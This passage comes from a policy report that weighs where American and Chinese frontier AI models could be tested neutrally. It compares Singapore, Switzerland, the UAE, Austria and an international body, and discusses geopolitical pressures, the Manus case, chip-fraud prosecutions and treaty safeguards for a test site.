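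Those ties could make an American loan easier, but they would damage the country's neutrality. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, so an Emirati government laboratory would be testing models from companies in which its own state had invested. G42, the main Emirati AI company, cut its ties to Chinese suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Washington allows G42 to buy advanced chips on condition that it meets American security and reporting requirements. Chinese observers could probably not enter a data centre with those chips unless Washington agreed. No Emirati body is known to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

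Nobody seems to have proposed another country by name as a neutral tester of American and Chinese models. Austria is the closest rival for the diplomatic role. Swissinfo reports that Vienna competed with Geneva for an international congress on neutrality. Austria is militarily neutral under its constitution, but as an EU member it must apply EU sanctions and the AI Act, so China could reasonably regard a laboratory there as part of the EU's system. Vienna's main advantage is that it hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has laboratories nearby for analysing nuclear samples.

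### An international organisation

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI might eventually need an agency like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems. Such an agency could hire American and Chinese staff and would not belong to its host country. If it were in Geneva, Swiss law would let the Federal Council protect the agency's premises and records from searches by the Swiss authorities. That would address part of the Crypto AG problem, but one of the agency's employees could still be a spy.

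A UN agency could run the tests only if its members agreed on a mandate and a budget. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. China prefers the UN and has proposed an AI organisation of its own in Shanghai. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) specialises in telecommunications and standards and has no laboratory for testing frontier models. It might seem a compromise because a Chinese secretary-general led it until the end of 2022 and an American has led it since.

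International organisations can also exclude a country. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. A Chinese developer would want to know in advance what would happen to its model after such a decision.

A small secretariat modelled on the OPCW would be easier to set up than an agency with its own laboratory. It would label the models with codes, add the controls and send everything to laboratories in several countries. Singapore AISI could run the tests of safeguards in different languages, and NTC might run the hacking tests once it had built a practice network. American and Chinese laboratories could qualify too, as they do for testing chemical samples. No single host would then need every skill, and losing one laboratory to political pressure would not end the testing. A model could leak from more places, however, so the secretariat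 should begin with open-weight models.

Any of these hosts could download open-weight models, so the access column below covers only closed models. The table includes Britain for comparison because it has the most testing experience of the countries listed, but its alliance with Washington rules it out as a neutral host.

| Host | Access to closed models | Capacity to test | Acceptance by both powers |
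|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Double-blind trial of an older Google model; no known access before release | Safety institute with multilingual and office-task tests; no published network attack | Scientists and companies from both countries attend its meetings; neither government has approved it as a tester |
| Switzerland | No known agreement | Alps, strong universities and Spiez; no state body that tests frontier models | Both have held talks in Geneva; Crypto AG and the sanctions on Russia count against it in Beijing |
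| United Arab Emirates | No known testing agreement, but close business ties to American developers | Large data centres and its own models; no known tests of dangerous abilities | Weak in Beijing because of American chip conditions and state investments |
| Austria | No known agreement | No known tester of frontier models | Militarily neutral, but bound by EU sanctions and AI law |
| International organisation | None; would need a mandate or voluntary loans | None yet; could use laboratories in several countries | China favours a UN role; Washington rejects central control |
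| Britain (for comparison) | American models before release, with an interruption this year | The strongest of these, with practice networks and a biology team | Not neutral |

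## How American and Chinese pressure affects Singapore's neutrality

Singapore is not neutral by law, and its leaders do not promise to stay out of every dispute. They say the country acts on principle instead of choosing sides, and they regard the trust this earns as an economic asset. In July 2025 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called Singapore stable, predictable, reliable and trusted, and described these qualities as "intangible assets that others would die to have", as Ang quotes him.

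Acting on principle can lead Singapore to take a side. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Singapore restricted exports of military goods and some electronics to Russia and barred its financial institutions from dealing with four Russian banks. These were its first such sanctions without a UN decision in more than forty years. Russia put Singapore on its list of unfriendly countries, along with Switzerland. Beijing would worry, as it would with a Swiss host, that Singapore might join sanctions in a war over Taiwan.

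Singapore also has much closer military ties to Washington than to Beijing. American ships and aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement that the two governments renewed in 2019 for another 15 years. Singapore's pilots train in the United States, and it has ordered 20 American F-35 fighters. But it is not a treaty ally of the United States, and it also holds exercises with Chinese forces. Beijing has known about these ties for decades and still uses Singapore for sensitive business. In 2015 Xi met Taiwan's president there, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since 1949.

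### The Manus case

Sceptics think this goodwill would not protect a test site. They argue that Washington and Beijing respect Singapore's legal status in ordinary business but disregard it when their own technology is involved, asking instead where the technology came from and who might get hold of it. Both would treat a test site this way, because it would hold some of the technology they guard most closely.

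Their main Chinese example is Manus, an AI agent that the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched in March 2025. The company raised $75 million in a round led by an American investor that May, closed its Chinese offices over the summer and moved to Singapore. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that the move let the company avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had not sought approval from Chinese regulators. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

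China's commerce ministry began an investigation in January 2026. In March regulators summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing, and the authorities later barred both from leaving China, according to Reuters' sources. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

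Meta complied with China's order to reverse the Manus deal. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus said it was becoming an independent business again and warned that some users might lose their data.

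The NDRC relied on the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which it had issued with the commerce ministry in December 2020. If investors fail to report a deal that needs a review, the regulator can order them to sell the shares or assets, or restore the situation that existed before the investment. *The Compliance Of The Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), by the Beijing law firm JT&N, adds that regulators look at the substance of a deal and not only its legal form.

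That principle mattered because Meta had bought a Singapore company. *Beijing Pulls a New Lever*, by the China policy consultancy Trivium, points out that the 2020 measures apply to transactions within Chinese territory, and that the NDRC's notice was a single sentence. *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, justifies the decision more fully. It says that Chinese engineers did the early research in China, and that the core business stayed there when the headquarters moved. The company then transferred its staff and technology abroad step by step. On this account, the move and the sale together took a Chinese business out of China and gave it to an American buyer.

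Trivium doubted that Beijing could enforce the order, since neither Meta nor Manus was in China. But Beijing had leverage that did not depend on Singapore's courts. It could stop the two founders from leaving China, and Chinese advertisers had supplied about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. Meta has not said whether either of these made it comply.

This supports the sceptics' claim about legal status, but it is weaker evidence about testing. Manus left without permission and sold itself to an American company, whereas a host would borrow a model with Beijing's consent, then return or delete it. The 2020 measures govern investments, so a loan would fall under China's technology export rules. Beijing also lets Chinese developers publish weights that any American company can download, so it may have objected more to one American company owning the team and its later work than to Americans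 seeing the technology.

The ECNS article's reasoning is nevertheless broad enough to worry a host. It treats the movement of people, technology and data with Chinese origins as a matter of national interest, and a test could involve all three. Manus had no model of its own; The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* explains that its agent ran on Western language models. If Beijing would intervene in the sale of such a company, it would probably want a say in each loan of an unpublished Chinese model, whatever a Singapore contract said.

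### The Nvidia server cases

After DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that performed almost as well as the best American ones, US officials began to investigate whether the company had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Nvidia had billed about 22% of a recent quarter's sales to Singapore. Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025) reports the Singapore government's reply that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Large companies often pay through a Singapore office for equipment that goes elsewhere, so the billing figure alone did not show smuggling.

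After receiving an anonymous tip, Singapore's police searched 22 sites on 26 February, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* quotes the law minister, K Shanmugam, as saying that no foreign government had asked for the investigation. American suppliers had sold servers to companies in Singapore, which shipped them on to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had gone further.

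Prosecutors put one alleged fraud at US$250 million and another at around US$140 million, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025). They charged a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies in July, when police also seized about S$1 million and blocked the sale of a S$55 million house, The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports. On 13 November they charged a fifth person and two more companies over 917 servers, which Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values at more than US$100 million. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* describes the cases against the first four as still pending, and there appears to have been no conviction after 21 months.

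These charges are for fraud, not for breaking American export law. The defendants allegedly lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore says it follows internationally agreed export controls but does not enforce those that another country imposes alone. Charging people with fraud lets it protect its reputation with American companies without enforcing Washington's own controls. The same approach could help a test site, since an employee who lied to a developer about who would use a borrowed model might also be committing fraud.

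Singapore and the United States are far from full cooperation in a related investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. American officials inspected the company in June 2025, which is how Singapore first learned of their interest in it, according to its home affairs ministry. Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence to charge a former director with offences over server purchases, but gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore has repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to help it get information from the server maker Supermicro, but has received little.

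Smuggling also happens outside Singapore. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. That is more than six times the combined value of the two frauds that Singapore's prosecutors first alleged.

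But Singapore faced new American restrictions despite its prosecutions. In early 2025 US lawmakers had singled it out in a letter calling for strict licensing of countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. The chip licence requirement of 16 November came three days after the latest charges, although the server cases may not have caused it.

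### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both powers now lead international groupings on AI, and both want Singapore as a member.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Launched | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Purpose | Secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to models | Cooperation on AI development, rules and technical standards |
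| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |
| Size | 24 signatories | 29 founding members |
| Southeast Asian members | Philippines, Singapore | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| Singapore's position | Founding signatory | Invited; still considering in September 2026 |

Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration at the first summit in Washington. The declaration covers cooperation on "frontier foundation models" as well as chips and data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. On 15 November 2026, Singapore and nine other countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on protecting sensitive technologies,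 including software and knowledge, from "undue access, influence, or control".

American officials describe the signatories of Pax Silica as partners in a competition. In The Straits Times' *American diplomats to ramp up efforts to help sell AI in Asia*, a State Department spokesperson contrasted what Washington offers them with the products of "our adversaries and competitors". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls the initiative a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

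If a host in Singapore let Chinese engineers watch a test of an American model, Washington could argue that this was the undue access the signatories had agreed to prevent. Beijing could ask whether Singapore would have to report what it learned about Chinese models to the Pax Silica working group on AI security, one of five planned groups. Neither reading follows from the published text, but a host agreement would have to rule out both.

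Singapore joined partly for economic reasons. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a professor at the National University of Singapore, told VietNamNet's *Một quốc gia Đông Nam Á rót gần 800 triệu USD* that membership could give the country a place in talks on chip ventures, some protection from supply shocks and access to the most advanced AI. The State Department promised partners a "clear, expedited path" to the latest hardware. But Singapore has moved closer to Washington without getting secure access in return. Membership did not exempt it from the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, and the new chip licence requirement came one day after the San Francisco Declaration.

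China's organisation has a more formal structure. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Teo told Singapore's parliament on 9 September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider relations with China and other AI initiatives. She thought it more useful to look at Singapore's whole relationship with each partner than to compare the two groupings one to one. Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision since.

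China invited Singapore to join its AI bloc even though Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, which suggests that Beijing does not regard that membership as conclusive proof of hostility. China may also simply want to win Singapore over. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials offered Southeast Asian countries "exclusive privileges" for their support. It also cites an August Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries they would lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined China's framework.

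Kazakhstan has already joined both groups. It signed Pax Silica in June (The Tribune, *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*) and co-founded the Chinese organisation three weeks later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). But it joined both before the reported American warning, and Singapore has more to lose from exclusion because it depends on American chips and investment.

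Singapore could show Beijing some balance with less political risk. In July CAICT, the Chinese government think tank that contributed to the second Singapore Consensus, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Singapore AISI could contribute test questions to that project without the government joining a Chinese-led organisation. Washington might still object, but it would have a harder time portraying shared test questions as Singapore changing sides.

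In September Singapore also backed a call by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, for control of frontier models. Neither Washington nor Beijing signed this declaration on access for independent evaluators, so Singapore was not simply adopting one power's policy. The declaration does not look perfectly neutral, since Finland and Norway have both signed Pax Silica. But its signatories ask American and Chinese developers for the same thing, which makes it a better basis for a test site than either grouping.

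### Trust for one purpose

People who favor Singapore as a host can accept most of this and still argue that a country can test models fairly without being neutral in everything. The United States gets Singapore's support on supply chains and China trades heavily with Singapore, but both might trust it to count how many hacking tasks a model completes.

Chinese and American companies already place this kind of limited trust in Singapore when they have commercial disputes. They are among the main foreign users of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, where private arbitrators settle contract disputes. A Chinese company that submits a dispute there needs to believe that the arbitrators will apply the agreed rules and that courts elsewhere will enforce their decision, but it does not need to approve of American warships at Changi.

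AI companies from both countries also keep coming to Singapore. Ang reports that OpenAI chose it for its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States, that Anthropic has been recruiting there, and that Tencent has increased its investment. Chinese companies offer people with doctorates in AI between $150,000 and $273,000 a year to work in Singapore. Ben Chester Cheong of the Singapore University of Social Sciences told The Standard that Chinese companies would keep moving there even after the Manus order, but would have to show that their operations had really moved and check whether they needed Chinese approval.

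Much of this commercial trust is in Singapore as a place to do business rather than as a test site. The American companies Ang mentions come for customers and engineers, and they can sell access to a model from Singapore while its weights stay in the United States. Some Chinese companies come to escape restrictions by both governments, a practice known as "Singapore washing". The chance to avoid these restrictions attracts the companies and makes both governments suspicious. The Lowy Institute's *Has Singapore made itself indispensable as a gateway for Chinese AI?* describes the country as building a bridge between Chinese companies and Western capital while "testing both superpowers' patience".

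A leak of model weights could also cost a company far more than a leak of customer records. Suppose a company thinks that anything it keeps in Singapore has a 1% chance of leaking each year. If a leak of customer records would cost it $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, which a profitable regional office can easily cover. If a leak of unpublished weights would cost it $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and the test brings in no revenue to offset it. The company could trust Singapore equally in both cases and still sensibly refuse the test.

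Governments also worry about harms that a company would not count, such as a rival's army using the stolen model. They cannot insure against such harms or recover the losses through arbitration. Testing also differs from arbitration because no treaty would make Washington or Beijing accept a test result, whereas most countries have signed a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

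Washington's approval of the F-35 sale shows that it trusts Singapore in some security matters, but Beijing may see the same sale as a reason to doubt Singapore's neutrality. A first loan of retired closed models would be better evidence that Singapore is a suitable host than either the sale or more company offices, if the models stayed secure and both governments accepted the results.

### What each power could do to a test site

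Neither government would need to attack Singapore's neutrality openly. Each controls things that a test site could not easily replace.

| Source of pressure | What it could do | Closest precedent | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Refuse licences for chips | Licence requirement of November 2026 | A licence for the site lasting several years; buying spare machines early |
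| Washington | Cut off closed models | Suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 | A written exemption for the site and its staff |
| Beijing | Keep engineers at home | Exit bans on the Manus founders | Advance permission to travel; a second team abroad |
| Beijing | Order a developer to pull out | The Manus order | Government approval before the loan; fixed rules for withdrawal |
| Either | Threaten Singapore over another matter | Reported American warning about WAICO | A separate agreement that keeps the site out of other disputes |
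| Either | Spy on the site | Attacks on Singapore's infrastructure in 2025 | A closed network that both sides have inspected |

Singapore has recently been a target of spying. In July 2025 it announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant links the group to China, though Singapore did not blame a country and the Chinese embassy rejected the link. American agencies would be just as interested in unpublished Chinese models as Chinese agencies would be in the weights of American models.

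Pressure could also work without any visible act. If Singapore's officials thought a bad score for an American model would endanger the next chip licence, they might delay the report or choose easier tasks without being asked. The rules should therefore set the tasks and the publication date before the test, and someone other than the ministers who negotiate chip licences should approve the report.

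### Treaty status, joint funding and a right of withdrawal

A treaty between Singapore, the United States and China could make the site a small international organisation. Singapore's government could then protect the site's premises and records from its own police and courts, as Switzerland's can. This would matter if, for example, American prosecutors investigating distillation asked Singapore for the site's logs. The home affairs ministry says that Singapore cooperates with foreign authorities "where appropriate", and the treaty could state in advance that handing over test records is not appropriate. The treaty should also require the organisation to waive this protection if an employee steals model weights, so that it doesn't shield the thief.

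Singapore already hosts an organisation of this kind, the Information Sharing Centre, which has collected reports of attacks on ships in Asia since 2006 under a regional agreement on piracy. China is a member, and the United States joined in 2014, so both powers were able to support a narrow technical body in Singapore while they disagreed about much else. However, the centre's treaty status did not prevent Trump from ordering the United States to leave the agreement in January 2026, along with dozens of other international bodies.

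A treaty would also do little to protect Chinese engineers still in China or American chips not yet delivered. Governments rarely give immunity to their own citizens, so Beijing could still stop an engineer at the airport. The treaty would have to include the export licences and travel permissions themselves, and require notice before either government could cancel them. With 90 days' notice, a two-week test could finish even if relations collapsed on its first day. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, which would weaken the guarantee, but it could at least agree to explain each use to the other members.

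Joint funding would give both powers a stake in the site, but if Washington and Beijing each paid half of a S$40 million budget, either could cripple the site by withholding S$20 million. If Singapore paid half and each power a quarter, the site would keep S$30 million after one of them stopped paying. A reserve equal to one year of both powers' contributions would let it finish its current work and move or delete the models safely. Singapore would gain influence by paying more, so its larger share should not give it extra votes on the tasks or the report.

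The right to withdraw a model may be the protection that developers want most, because it would let them recover control in a crisis without seeking an order from a Singapore court. But a government could ruin the test by using this right to suppress a bad result. Suppose a model has completed 40 of its first 50 hacking tasks, and its developer then demands that the site delete the weights and publish nothing. The site could delete the weights but announce that the developer had withdrawn after 50 tasks. Readers would not learn the score, but they might reasonably suspect that it was bad. This would discourage late withdrawals while still letting developers have their weights deleted.

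Deletion is also hard to prove, because someone could have copied the weights before the site wiped the disks. Witnesses could check the logs for earlier transfers and watch the site destroy the disks. If the weights were in a secure enclave, the developer could also destroy the only key that decrypts them. None of this would fully reassure a government that already suspected the site of theft.

Legal rights can also take too long to enforce. In November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan. Singapore argued that the vehicles were state property and therefore immune from seizure, and Hong Kong released them about two months later. A test site that waited that long for a disputed server, licence or engineer would miss a two-week testing window before a model's release. The site should therefore have everything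 it needs in the building before a test begins, including the weights, spare parts and people who can run the model.
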